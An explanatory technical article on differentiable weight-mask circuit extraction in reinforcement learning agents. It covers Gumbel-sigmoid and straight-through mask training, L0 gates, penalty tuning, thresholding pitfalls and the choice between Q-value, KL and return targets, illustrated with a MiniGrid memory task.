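# Differentiable circuit extraction in reinforcement learning agents: small subnetworks that preserve task performance

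## Agents, subnetworks and circuits

Differentiable circuit extraction finds a small working part inside a trained neural network. The researcher freezes the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and then learns which of them can be set to zero while the network still does a chosen task. This learning uses gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers an error. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda, 2025) reports that the agent DreamerV3 kept its full task performance with as little as 0.16% of its parameters.

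The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most work in the field concerns language models. An agent differs from a language model because its actions change the input it receives next.

### A small agent with something to remember

In reinforcement learning (RL), a network receives an observation of its environment and outputs an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. This repeats until the episode ends. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the rewards, and the resulting network is called an RL agent.

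The *Memory* task in MiniGrid, the Farama Foundation's set of small grid worlds, is a convenient example. The agent starts in a small room with an object in it. A narrow hallway leads from the room to a fork with an object at each end, and the agent has to go to the one that matches the object in the room. The agent observes a patch of 7 by 7 squares, and it can turn left, turn right, move forward and so on. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for reaching the matching object and zero for failure. If the limit is 100 steps, an agent that reaches the match at step 20 earns 0.82.

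The return is the total reward in an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Here the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount ($\gamma = 1$), so the return equals that reward, 0.82. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The goal of training is a policy with high expected return.

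The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy. Suppose the agent is one step away from the wrong object. Moving forward has a Q-value of zero because the episode ends without reward. Turning around has a Q-value of 0.73 if the agent then walks back and reaches the right object at step 30. Some agents compute Q-values and take the action with the highest one, while others output action probabilities directly.

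The agent needs memory when the map is so large that the first room is out of view at the split, because the observation there doesn't depend on which object was in that room. A feed-forward network's output depends only on the current observation, so it can only guess, and its expected return drops to about 0.41. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, the recurrent state, from each step to the next: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current observation. If $h$ still holds information about the object in the first room (the cue) after the agent has walked down the hallway, later layers can combine that information with the two objects now in view.

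DreamerV3 keeps a recurrent state of this kind in a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer with learned gates that control how much of the old state carries over. The model's size varies with the task. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one version with 512 recurrent units and 8.7 million parameters, and another with 4,096 units and 200.7 million parameters. Some of these parameters let the agent remember the cue.

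### Masks and the extraction problem

The $N$ weights of a trained agent form a list $w$. A weight mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones of the same length. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives $w' = w \odot m$, which keeps the trained weights where the mask is one and removes the other connections by setting their weights to zero. For example, the mask (1, 0, 1) turns the weights (0.8, −1.2, 0.3) into (0.8, 0, 0.3). The network with weights $w'$ is a subnetwork. Its retained fraction is the number of kept weights divided by the number of weights counted, and its sparsity is one minus the retained fraction.

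The extraction problem is to hold $w$ fixed and find an $m$ with few ones such that the masked network still does the task. Writing $J$ for expected return and $\varepsilon$ for a small tolerated loss, one can put it as

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \sum_i m_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(w \odot m) \ge J(w) - \varepsilon.$$

In practice, researchers optimise a substitute for this ideal. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, train a mask to keep the agent's Q-values close to the original ones, with a penalty that encourages it to remove weights, and compare returns only afterwards. A network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ possible masks, too many to try one at a time. Even 300 weights give more masks than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore search for a mask by gradient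 descent, which is why the method is called "differentiable".

The method comes from work on supervised networks, which learn from labelled examples. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) introduced it in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to find out whether such networks divide into parts with separate functions. They used only binary masks because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so change the function that the network performs. A binary mask can only remove weights, so the remaining ones keep their values from the original training.

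### Circuits and mechanisms

Any mask, even a random one, yields a subnetwork, but calling a subnetwork a circuit makes a claim about what it does in the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) treats a network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry the output of one component into another. A circuit is then a subgraph with a distinct function. For an agent, a set of unmasked weights can similarly be proposed as the circuit responsible for a behaviour.

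The mechanism is the computation that the intact network actually performs to produce the behaviour, and the circuit is supposed to describe it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes much the same distinction, with circuits as one means of representing mechanisms. The distinction is easy to lose in practice because papers often call whatever their search returns "the circuit", even though a proposed circuit can misdescribe the mechanism.

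Researchers usually test a proposed circuit in two ways. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour alone, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. With $M$ for performance,

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{circuit alone})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model without circuit})}{M(\text{full model})}.$$

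The agent in the hallway has a return of 0.82, so a subnetwork with a return of 0.80 has a sufficiency of about 0.98. If deleting the same weights from the full agent removes only its memory, the agent still walks to the split and guesses, for a return of 0.41. Necessity is then only 0.5, even though the memory is completely gone. A subnetwork with no memory can likewise reach a sufficiency of 0.5 by guessing. The scores therefore mean little unless one knows what return an agent gets without the ability in question.

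Testing a circuit "alone" can also mean different things. For the language-model circuits that Barez and colleagues mostly discuss, researchers usually replace the signals outside the circuit with signals recorded on a different input. A weight mask instead sets the weights outside the circuit to zero.

Csordás and colleagues ran both tests on a supervised recurrent network that had learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, modulo 100. When they kept only the weights selected by the mask for the first pair, the network got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second, which is chance. When they inverted the mask, deleting only those weights, accuracy fell to 2% on the first pair and stayed at 100% on the second. Few results are this clean, and this one depends on the two functions using almost entirely different weights. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary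 and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

A circuit that passes both tests still needs to be explained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing a network, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. A learned mask helps with decomposition, but it doesn't show what the remaining weights do.

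### Neighbouring ideas

Engineers have long pruned networks to reduce their size and the compute needed to run them. Circuit extraction can set the same weights to zero, but its purpose and standard of success are different. Someone pruning for efficiency can retrain the remaining weights, and doesn't care whether the pruned network works the way the original did as long as its outputs are good. In circuit extraction, the pruned network must work the way the original did. A mask that kept the agent's return by switching it to a new strategy would therefore give a misleading circuit, even if it compressed the network well.

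Lottery tickets are more similar to extracted circuits. The lottery ticket hypothesis, as Liu and colleagues summarise it, holds that a dense network contains sparse subnetworks that can reach comparable performance when trained in isolation from their initial weights. Researchers have also looked for such subnetworks in RL agents. But the hypothesis is about what a sparse network can learn when it is trained again, and the resulting weights need not resemble those of the dense network. Circuit extraction does not retrain the weights, and its claims are about what the trained network already contains.

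Another confusion comes from language models, where RL fine-tuning seems to alter surprisingly few weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training and found between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, against 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Rounding explains part of this. The models store weights in a 16-bit format with few digits of precision, so a small enough update leaves the stored number unchanged, and the apparent sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. The unchanged weights also still take part in every computation, so setting them to zero would presumably destroy the model.

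Finally, some papers use RL to find circuits in other models. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an RL agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The agent removes edges from the model's graph, and its reward depends on how few edges remain and whether they still reproduce the model's predictions closely enough. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses RL to search a language model for sufficient circuits, and includes a gradient-trained mask among its baselines. At equal sparsity, and on the prompts used for the search, only the methods that checked candidates with a verifier found sufficient circuits, which is a reason for caution about masks in language models. Neither paper looks for circuits inside the RL agent itself.

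### Why mask individual weights

Researchers who study agents don't simply use the well-developed tools for circuit discovery because most of them are built for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's natural parts are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward blocks. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, for example, works on a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges between such parts, and it kept 68 of them for one behaviour. Liu and colleagues point out that methods of this type do not apply directly to simpler or fundamentally different networks.

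Many RL agents are small networks. The standard agent in *ForagerSim* (2026), a benchmark for navigation, consists of one network that chooses actions and another that estimates returns, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. If each weight matrix is treated as a block, the action network is a chain of three blocks, and none can be pruned because removing any one disconnects input from output. Pruning individual weights leaves many more options, since the middle matrix alone has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Larger agents mix several kinds of layer. The one in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) passes images through a convolutional encoder, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, then through a recurrent layer, and then through small feed-forward heads.

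A weight mask can be applied to all of these layers because they are all made of weights. Csordás and colleagues applied theirs to feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. They also had a more principled argument against masking whole units, which they compared to wires that only transmit information. In a recurrent layer, the current input and the stored state can drive the same gate through different weights. A unit mask has to keep or remove both routes together, while a weight mask can keep only the one that carries the cue.

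Masking individual weights has drawbacks. A recurrent layer reuses the same weights at every time step, so a single mask entry applies when the cue arrives, along the hallway and at the split. The mask alone is not enough to determine at which of these moments the weight matters. Barez and colleagues find that learned masks usually give sparser circuits than methods that test or score components, but they add that the optimisation introduces randomness and is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

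Even if the search works and one weight in a thousand is enough for the memory agent to score its 0.82, that low fraction could reflect either a compact computation inside the trained agent or just a network far bigger than its task required. Remembering one object might take about the same number of weights in either size of DreamerV3, but a thousandth of the smaller one is 8,700 weights and a thousandth of the larger one is 200,700.

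The other question is whether a subnetwork that is sufficient for the task uses the same mechanism as the full agent. Barez and colleagues, writing about simplified stand-ins for language models, warn that two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms. A masked agent is, strictly speaking, a different network from the original. The search picks a mask that scores well from an enormous number of possible deletions, and that mask may open a route from cue to choice that the intact agent never used. The subnetwork would then be sufficient for the task using only the agent's own weights, but it would not show how the intact agent remembers.

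## How a weight mask is trained by gradient descent

A mask entry is either zero or one, so gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps. Gradient descent instead trains the probability of keeping each weight. Lowering that probability from 0.90 to 0.89 changes the expected error slightly, and that change determines the direction of the next adjustment. Csordás and colleagues built their algorithm on this idea, and Liu and colleagues use a variant of it on their underwater agent.

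### The algorithm step by step

Every weight $w_i$ gets a mask logit $l_i$, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(l) = 1/(1+e^{-l})$ turns the logit into a keep probability between 0 and 1. All logits start at about 2.2, which corresponds to a keep probability of 0.9, so training begins with a nearly complete network. Training then changes only the logits.

At each training step the algorithm draws a random mask. For each weight it draws two random numbers, $U_1$ and $U_2$, uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes

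$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right).$$

The weight stays in for this step if $s_i > 0.5$ and drops out otherwise. With a logit of 2.2 and $\tau = 1$, the draws $U_1 = 0.3$ and $U_2 = 0.6$ give $s \approx 0.79$, so the weight stays in. With the same logit and $\tau$, the draws $U_1 = 0.02$ and $U_2 = 0.8$ give $s \approx 0.34$, so it drops out.

This formula is the Gumbel-sigmoid, which adds random noise to a logit and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1, with temperature $\tau$. The noise is distributed so that the weight survives with probability exactly $\sigma(l)$. The weight survives when $s > 0.5$, which happens when $U_1 > U_2^{e^{l}}$. For a given $U_2$ this has probability $1 - U_2^{e^{l}}$, and averaging over $U_2$ gives $1 - 1/(e^{l}+1) = \sigma(l)$. At the start $e^{l} = 9$, so the probability is $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$.

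A weighted coin flip would produce the same masks. The advantage of $s$ is that it varies smoothly with the logit and therefore has a slope. The straight-through estimator combines the two:

$$b_i = [\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5} - s_i]_{\text{stop}} + s_i .$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5}$ is one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't, and "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. In the forward pass the two copies of $s_i$ cancel, and $b_i$ is exactly zero or one. In the backward pass the bracket contributes nothing, so only the slope of $s_i$ remains. With $L$ for the loss and $w'_i = w_i b_i$ for the masked weight, the logit's gradient is

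$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w'_i}\; w_i \; \frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{\tau}.$$

The network runs with a hard mask, but gradient descent updates the logit as if the mask were soft. This makes the gradient approximate, but Csordás and colleagues point out that its errors don't build up from layer to layer, because the masks act directly on the weights and every gradient path passes through at most one estimator.

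The keep probability does not depend on the temperature $\tau$. Csordás and colleagues conclude that one can choose $\tau$ freely, and they set it to 1, because it otherwise only scales the gradient by $1/\tau$, and their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels such scaling by dividing each step by the typical size of the gradient. This argument is not quite complete, because $s$ also depends on $\tau$. At a low temperature, nearly all draws land close to 0 or 1, where $s(1-s)$ is tiny, and only the few draws near 0.5 contribute much to the gradient. Temperature matters more in methods that use soft values in the forward pass. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), for example, lowers it during training so that the soft mask is almost binary before a threshold makes it fully binary.

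A single random mask gives a noisy gradient because the effect of one weight depends on which others the mask removes. Csordás and colleagues therefore split each batch, usually 128 examples, into four parts and apply a different mask to each. They use eight masks in harder cases, such as training weights and masks together. *Differentiable Weight Masks for Domain Transfer* (2023) uses the same method for stability.

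So far nothing encourages the mask to remove weights. The full loss adds a sparsity penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i .$$

For an agent, $L_{\text{task}}$ might measure how far the masked network's Q-values are from the original ones. The penalty contributes the same constant gradient $\alpha$ to every logit, which pushes the logits down. If a weight has no effect on the output, its logit receives only this gradient, and Adam lowers it by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small $\alpha$ is. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Csordás and colleagues used for arithmetic tasks, the logit falls from 2.2 to zero in about 220 of the 20,000 training steps. If the weight matters, the error rises whenever the weight is masked out, and the gradient of $L_{\text{task}}$ pushes its logit back up.

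After training, a fixed threshold replaces the random draws. The final mask keeps weight $i$ if $\sigma(l_i) > 0.5$, or equivalently if $l_i > 0$. Csordás and colleagues found that most keep probabilities finish close to 0 or 1, so few weights are near the threshold.

### Why the mask is binary

If mask values between 0 and 1 rescaled the weights, a mask could change what a neuron computes. For example, a neuron that outputs $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ is active only when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. The mask (1, 0.5) turns it into $\max(0, x_1 - 0.5\,x_2)$, which is also active when $x_1$ is only 0.7 times $x_2$. Such changes across thousands of weights amount to retraining the network, and the result provides little evidence about what the original weights computed.

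A binary mask can turn this neuron into only four possible neurons, including the original and the empty one. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because deletions alone can also change what a network does. *Piggyback* (2018) uses this effect to adapt a pretrained image network to new tasks by learning binary masks over its fixed weights.

The L0 gate is a compromise between binary and continuous masks. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, designed it for networks that become sparse while they learn, with weights and gates trained together. (The L0 norm of a list is the number of its non-zero entries.) They objected to the straight-through estimator because its gradients are biased, and to ordinary soft gates because those never reach zero. Their gate takes a soft sample, stretches it slightly beyond the range from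 0 to 1, and clips off what sticks out:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log U - \log(1-U) + l}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)).$$

The noise has the same distribution as in the Gumbel-sigmoid, and $\beta$ is again a temperature. Clipping makes the gate exactly zero or exactly one with positive probability. Between those values its actual gradient is nonzero, so training doesn't require a straight-through estimator. The gate's distribution is called "hard concrete".

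The probability that a gate is not zero is $\sigma(l + \beta \log 11)$, which *DPMA* (2026) derives step by step. The sum of these probabilities over all gates is the expected number of non-zero weights, and Louizos and colleagues use this sum as the penalty.

For circuit extraction, the drawback of these gates is that they can take values between zero and one. With $l = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, the value in *DPMA*, the gate is exactly zero in 17% of draws, exactly one in another 17%, and a fraction in the remaining two thirds. The gate can also remain fractional after training. The final gate, without noise, is $1.2\,\sigma(l) - 0.1$ clipped to $[0, 1]$, which equals one only if $\sigma(l)$ is at least 0.917 and zero only if $\sigma(l)$ is at most 0.083. Anything in between rescales the weight, which Csordás and colleagues wanted to rule out. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*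 (2021) nevertheless uses these gates to look for subnetworks in pretrained encoders. Getting a strictly binary circuit from them requires rounding the gates at the end.

### One weight by hand

The smallest possible network multiplies its input $x$ by one weight $w$. Suppose the masked version should reproduce the original output, and suppose that the mask is deterministic, as it is for Liu and colleagues. They draw no random numbers: $m$ is one when $\sigma(l) > 0.5$ and zero otherwise, and the backward pass uses the slope of $\sigma(l)$. The loss is

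$$(wx - mwx)^2 + \lambda\,\sigma(l).$$

Let $c = w^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, the average squared error that results from deleting the weight. Averaged over inputs, the first term is $c(1-m)^2$, and the gradient on the logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l} = \sigma'(l)\,\big[\lambda - 2c(1-m)\big], \qquad \sigma'(l) = \sigma(l)(1-\sigma(l)).$$

While the weight is on, $m = 1$ and the bracket equals $\lambda$, so the logit falls at a rate that doesn't depend on $c$. A vital weight and a useless one drift towards the threshold in the same way, because the masked output has no error at that point and the gradient of the error term is zero.

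Once the weight is off, the bracket becomes $\lambda - 2c$. If $2c > \lambda$, the logit rises again; otherwise the weight stays off.

With $w = 0.5$ and $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$, $c$ is 0.25. For $\lambda = 0.1$ the bracket is 0.1 when the weight is on and −0.4 when it is off. The logit falls slowly until it crosses zero, rises in one step by four times the size of a downward step, and then starts falling again. Under plain gradient descent the weight is therefore on for about four steps out of five. If training stops on a step when the weight is off, the final mask lacks a weight that the network needs.

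Deleting this weight raises the loss by $c$, but the straight-through estimator puts the increase at 0 when the weight is on and $2c$ when it is off. The estimator follows the tangent at the current mask value all the way to the other value, and the parabola $c(1-m)^2$ has slope 0 at $m=1$ and $-2c$ at $m=0$. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) shows that the estimator is in general a first-order approximation of this kind. It also proposes a correction, ReinMax, which averages the slopes at both ends and gives the correct value in this example, $(0 + 2c)/2 = c$. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), this correction makes the gradient much noisier.

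Random sampling achieves part of the same averaging. If the weight is on with probability $p = \sigma(l)$, and the backward pass still uses $\sigma'(l)$, the average bracket is

$$\lambda - 2c(1-p).$$

A vital weight's logit now gets pushed up even when it is already high, because the weight still drops out occasionally and the resulting error favors keeping it. The two forces balance at $p = 1 - \lambda/2c$, which is 0.8 with the numbers above. Under a deterministic mask, the weight was on only 80% of the time, but its keep probability now stays at 0.8, so the threshold reliably keeps it.

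The criterion for keeping a weight also improves. The balance point is above 0.5 exactly when $c > \lambda$, meaning that deleting the weight adds more to the loss than keeping it does. The deterministic mask pushes a deleted weight back whenever $c > \lambda/2$, so weights with $c$ between $\lambda/2$ and $\lambda$ keep switching on and off even though removing them would lower the loss.

In the algorithm of Csordás and colleagues, the balance differs from that in this simple version because the slope, $s(1-s)$, varies from draw to draw and the penalty has a constant gradient. With $c = 0.25$ and $\alpha \approx 8 \times 10^{-7}$, the strength they used for one arithmetic task, the forces balance only at a keep probability above 0.9999. This fits their observation that keep probabilities end up near 0 or 1.

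In a network with many weights, the gradient can favor keeping a weight on even under a deterministic mask. If the output is already wrong because other weights are missing, the gradient indicates whether this weight reduces or increases the error. But if the mask starts with every weight on, the gradient carries almost no information about which weights matter until some are removed. This is because a mask entry's gradient is $w_i$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight itself, which is close to zero on average in a fully trained network.

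### Variations on the method

Liu and colleagues start their logits as small random numbers around zero, so about half of the weights are off at the first step. This avoids the uninformative complete mask, but the network starts out badly damaged. A path through three layers uses three weights, so it is intact 73% of the time at a keep probability of 0.9 and only 12.5% of the time at 0.5. The starting value is easy to get wrong. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reuses the algorithm of Csordás and colleagues to remove misleading cues from image classifiers, but sets the logit to 0.9 rather than the keep probability. The keep probability is then only 0.71, and the three-layer path survives 36% of the time.

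The penalties also differ. Liu and colleagues use $\lambda \sum_i \sigma(l_i)$, whose gradient with respect to a logit is $\lambda\,\sigma'(l)$. This gradient is $0.25\lambda$ at a keep probability of 0.5, $0.09\lambda$ at 0.9 and about $0.01\lambda$ at 0.01, so it becomes small as the keep probability nears 0 or 1. The gradient of the penalty on raw logits never shrinks, and that penalty has no minimum, so an unneeded weight's logit keeps falling throughout training. If the weight becomes useful later, its logit must rise a long way before the weight is likely to be kept.

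With a sampled mask, $\sum_i \sigma(l_i)$ is the expected number of kept weights, so $\lambda$ is the penalty per expected kept weight. This no longer holds for a deterministic mask, where a weight with logit 0.1 adds 0.52 to the sum and one with logit 3 adds 0.95, even though the mask keeps both. Training can then reduce the penalty by moving logits closer to the threshold, without removing any weights.

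Neither sampled nor deterministic masks are clearly better. Sampling tries both keeping and removing each weight, and it can restore weights that were removed earlier. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), which trains noisy gates over frozen weights, gives this as a reason for drawing new noise at each step. A deterministic mask has less noise, and the mask used at the end of training is also the final mask.

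The best evidence for deterministic masks comes from language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, pruned small language models trained on Python code with masks over neurons and channels. Each mask entry is a step function of one parameter, and the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. They clamped the parameter between −1 and 1 so that it could not drift too far from the threshold to cross back. They also tried L0 gates but could not beat their own method with them. However, they used an automated search of 256 pruning runs to find good settings for each combination of model and task, and the early rounds generally gave poor results. A deterministic mask with default settings might therefore do much worse, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for weight masks in RL agents.

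| | Mask during training | Penalty | Start | Final mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | random, 0 or 1 | sum of logits | keep probability 0.9 | keep if $\sigma(l) > 0.5$ |
| Liu and colleagues | deterministic, 0 or 1 | sum of $\sigma(l)$ | logits near 0 | keep if $\sigma(l) > 0.5$ |
| Louizos and colleagues | random, 0 to 1 | expected number of non-zero gates | similar value for all gates | noise-free gate, possibly a fraction |
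| Gao and colleagues | deterministic, 0 or 1 | number of kept components | just above the threshold | as many components as a target loss requires |

### How strong the penalty should be

The size of the final subnetwork depends directly on $\alpha$, so a sparsity figure means little without some rule for choosing $\alpha$. Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the full task the network originally learned. They raise $\alpha$ until performance starts to drop, then lower it slightly until performance is adequate again, for instance above 95% of the original. They then use this value to train masks on parts of the task.

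If $\alpha$ is too low, the subnetwork keeps weights that its task doesn't need. Two subnetworks for different tasks then overlap because both contain the same unneeded weights. Someone comparing them might conclude that both tasks rely on the same parts of the network, or that the network has no separate parts.

If $\alpha$ is too high, the mask discards weights that the task needs, and in the extreme case it discards all of them. Gao and colleagues often saw this total collapse when they used L0 gates to train sparse language models under a strong penalty, and they stopped it by setting a lower bound on the penalty. The collapse is hard to reverse because when all the weights leading out of a layer are zero, no task gradient reaches the layers before it, and only the penalty still changes their logits.

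Under the 95% rule, a masked agent can pass even if the penalty has removed weights that the intact agent uses in rare cases. For the memory agent with a return of 0.82, the threshold is about 0.78, which a masked agent could reach by behaving perfectly in nineteen episodes and failing in the twentieth.

Csordás and colleagues report that the exact value of $\alpha$ matters little and that a good value carries over between networks with layers of 800 and 2,000 units. But on one language task they used a penalty about 33 times stronger for a transformer than for a recurrent network, and across five kinds of mathematics problem their values differ by up to a factor of 20. Both figures are for the penalty multiplied by the batch size, which is how they specify it. The penalty will therefore probably need to be tuned again for a new agent.

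One can also fix the size of the mask in advance. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) replaces the constant penalty with one whose strength is trainable and grows while the masks miss a target sparsity. *GRASPrune* (2026) uses no penalty. At every step it selects a hard mask that fits a budget and updates the underlying scores with a straight-through gradient. The paper avoids random gates, arguing that they can be unstable when the budget is strict. Both methods come from work on making language models more efficient to run, where the budget is known. In circuit extraction the size is unknown, so one would have to repeat the training at several budgets to find where performance drops.

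### When the threshold deletes too much

A mask that works well when sampled during training can still fail when its keep probabilities are thresholded at the end. Suppose that any one of fifty weights is enough to carry a signal out of the input layer, and that each has a keep probability of 0.1. A random mask keeps five of them on average and drops all fifty with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so the network almost always works. But the final threshold removes every weight whose keep probability is below 0.5, so it removes all fifty and the signal is lost.

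The penalty readily leads to this situation. When one of the fifty weights drops out, another nearly always replaces it, so the error hardly rises and its gradient does little to push the logit up. Since the weights are interchangeable, their logits start at the same value, get the same gradient on average and fall together. A single weight with a keep probability of 0.995 would be just as reliable, and the expected number of kept weights would be one instead of five. But only random differences between the logits can single one out. A weight whose logit gets slightly ahead is kept more often, and the error gradient then pushes that logit up more strongly, so longer training may eventually separate one weight from the rest, though there is no guarantee that this happens in time.

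Csordás and colleagues ran into this with a recurrent network on SCAN, a dataset of short commands such as "jump twice" that the network translates into sequences of actions. The network represented each word by a list of numbers far longer than a vocabulary of 13 input words requires, and there were many equivalent ways to connect these numbers to the next layer. The threshold removed the entire layer of connections. They fixed this by shortening the lists to 16 numbers and retraining the network. Retraining worked for a small model of their own, but it isn't an option for someone who wants to study an agent as it is. Wide input layers are common in agents too, so the same problem could occur there.

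Research on logic gate networks calls a similar problem the discretisation gap, which is the change in performance when a soft trained model becomes a hard final one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) shrinks it by adding noise and making hard choices in the forward pass, with soft values only in the backward pass. The algorithm of Csordás and colleagues already does this. But training still improves the average performance of many random masks, and the final mask may be very unlike them. In the example with fifty weights, only one random mask in 200 is as empty as the final one.

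The simplest safeguard is to test the thresholded network and check the distribution of keep probabilities before trusting it. If many probabilities are well away from 0 and 1, the cutoff at 0.5 is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues avoid a fixed cutoff. After training, they search for the smallest number of components that reaches a target loss, and they note that it sometimes differs substantially from the number left by training. In the example of the fifty weights, this search would keep at least one, because the loss would be too high without any of them.

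The threshold can also keep too many weights. Suppose two separate routes through the network can each perform the task alone, and each consists of two weights with a keep probability of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all four weights, although two would be enough. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) makes the general point for logic gates that choosing the most likely option at each gate need not give the best network overall, even if performance doesn't change when the soft model is converted to a hard one. For weight masks, this means a subnetwork can pass its performance test after thresholding and still be larger than necessary.

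## What the masked agent is asked to preserve

The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ determines which weights survive the penalty. For an image classifier, it can be the error on the labels. An agent has no labels, so the researcher has to choose whether the masked agent should match the original's Q-values, its action probabilities or only its return.

### Three targets

Liu and colleagues match Q-values. With $Q_m$ for the masked network's estimates, their loss is

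$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[(Q(s,a) - Q_m(s,a))^2\big].$$

This loss penalizes every change in the Q-values, including changes that do not affect behaviour. Adding 5 to every Q-value leaves the agent's choices the same but adds 25 per action to the loss. A small error that reverses a choice, however, adds little to it.

Both problems can arise in the memory agent. In the hallway, walking on has a Q-value of 0.82. Turning left has a Q-value of 0.802, because turning left and then back wastes two of the 100 steps. An error of 0.01 in each value, in opposite directions, is enough to make the agent turn. Next to the wrong object, the Q-values are 0 and 0.73, so even an error of 0.3 in each doesn't change the agent's choice.

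| | In the hallway | Next to the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Original Q-values | forward 0.820, turn 0.802 | forward 0, turn 0.73 |
| Masked Q-values | forward 0.810, turn 0.812 | forward 0.30, turn 0.43 |
| Does the choice change? | yes | no |
| Squared error, summed | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
| KL divergence, $\tau = 1$ | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.36 | almost 0 |

The squared error is 900 times larger in the case where nothing changes.

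The second target is the action distribution. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_s \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_m(a \mid s)}.$$

If the agent outputs Q-values, a softmax first turns them into probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is now the policy's temperature, not the mask's. Adding a constant to all Q-values doesn't change this loss, because the constant cancels. The temperature determines whether the loss penalizes the error in the hallway. At $\tau = 1$, both policies give the actions in the hallway nearly equal probabilities, and the loss ranks the two cases in the same order as squared error does, but at $\tau = 0.01$ the order reverses.

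In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) compared these losses on Atari games by training new "student" networks to imitate existing agents, not by masking the agents themselves. On Breakout, a student trained with squared error reached 33.9% of the original agent's score, against 94.7% with KL divergence at a temperature of 0.01. The loss mattered much less on Pong and Freeway, where students trained with squared error reached at least 94% of the original score. Training had reduced the squared error, and the researchers attribute the low Breakout score to choices that depend on very small differences in Q-values. Those differences are in the original agent's Q-values, so a mask trained on squared error would face the same problem.

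The direction of the divergence also matters. If the original agent takes each of two actions half the time and the masked agent takes the first 99% of the time, the formula above gives 1.61, but swapping $\pi$ and $\pi_m$ gives 0.64. The original formula penalises the masked agent for dropping actions the original agent takes, while the swapped version mainly penalises it for taking actions the original agent rarely takes. The first seems the better default for circuit extraction, since a circuit that has lost half of the agent's behaviour is incomplete.

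The third target is return itself, with the loss $-J(w \odot m)$. Gradients can't usually pass through the environment, so one would estimate them from complete episodes:

$$\nabla_l J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\, \nabla_l \log \pi_m(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards. This raises the probability of actions that good returns followed, and it is much noisier than imitation.

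Training a mask to maximize return doesn't penalize a change of strategy that earns as much, and it favours changes that earn more. The original agent affects this training only through its frozen weights. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* reports that masks improved undertrained versions of the agent, which means the masked versions no longer behaved as the originals did.

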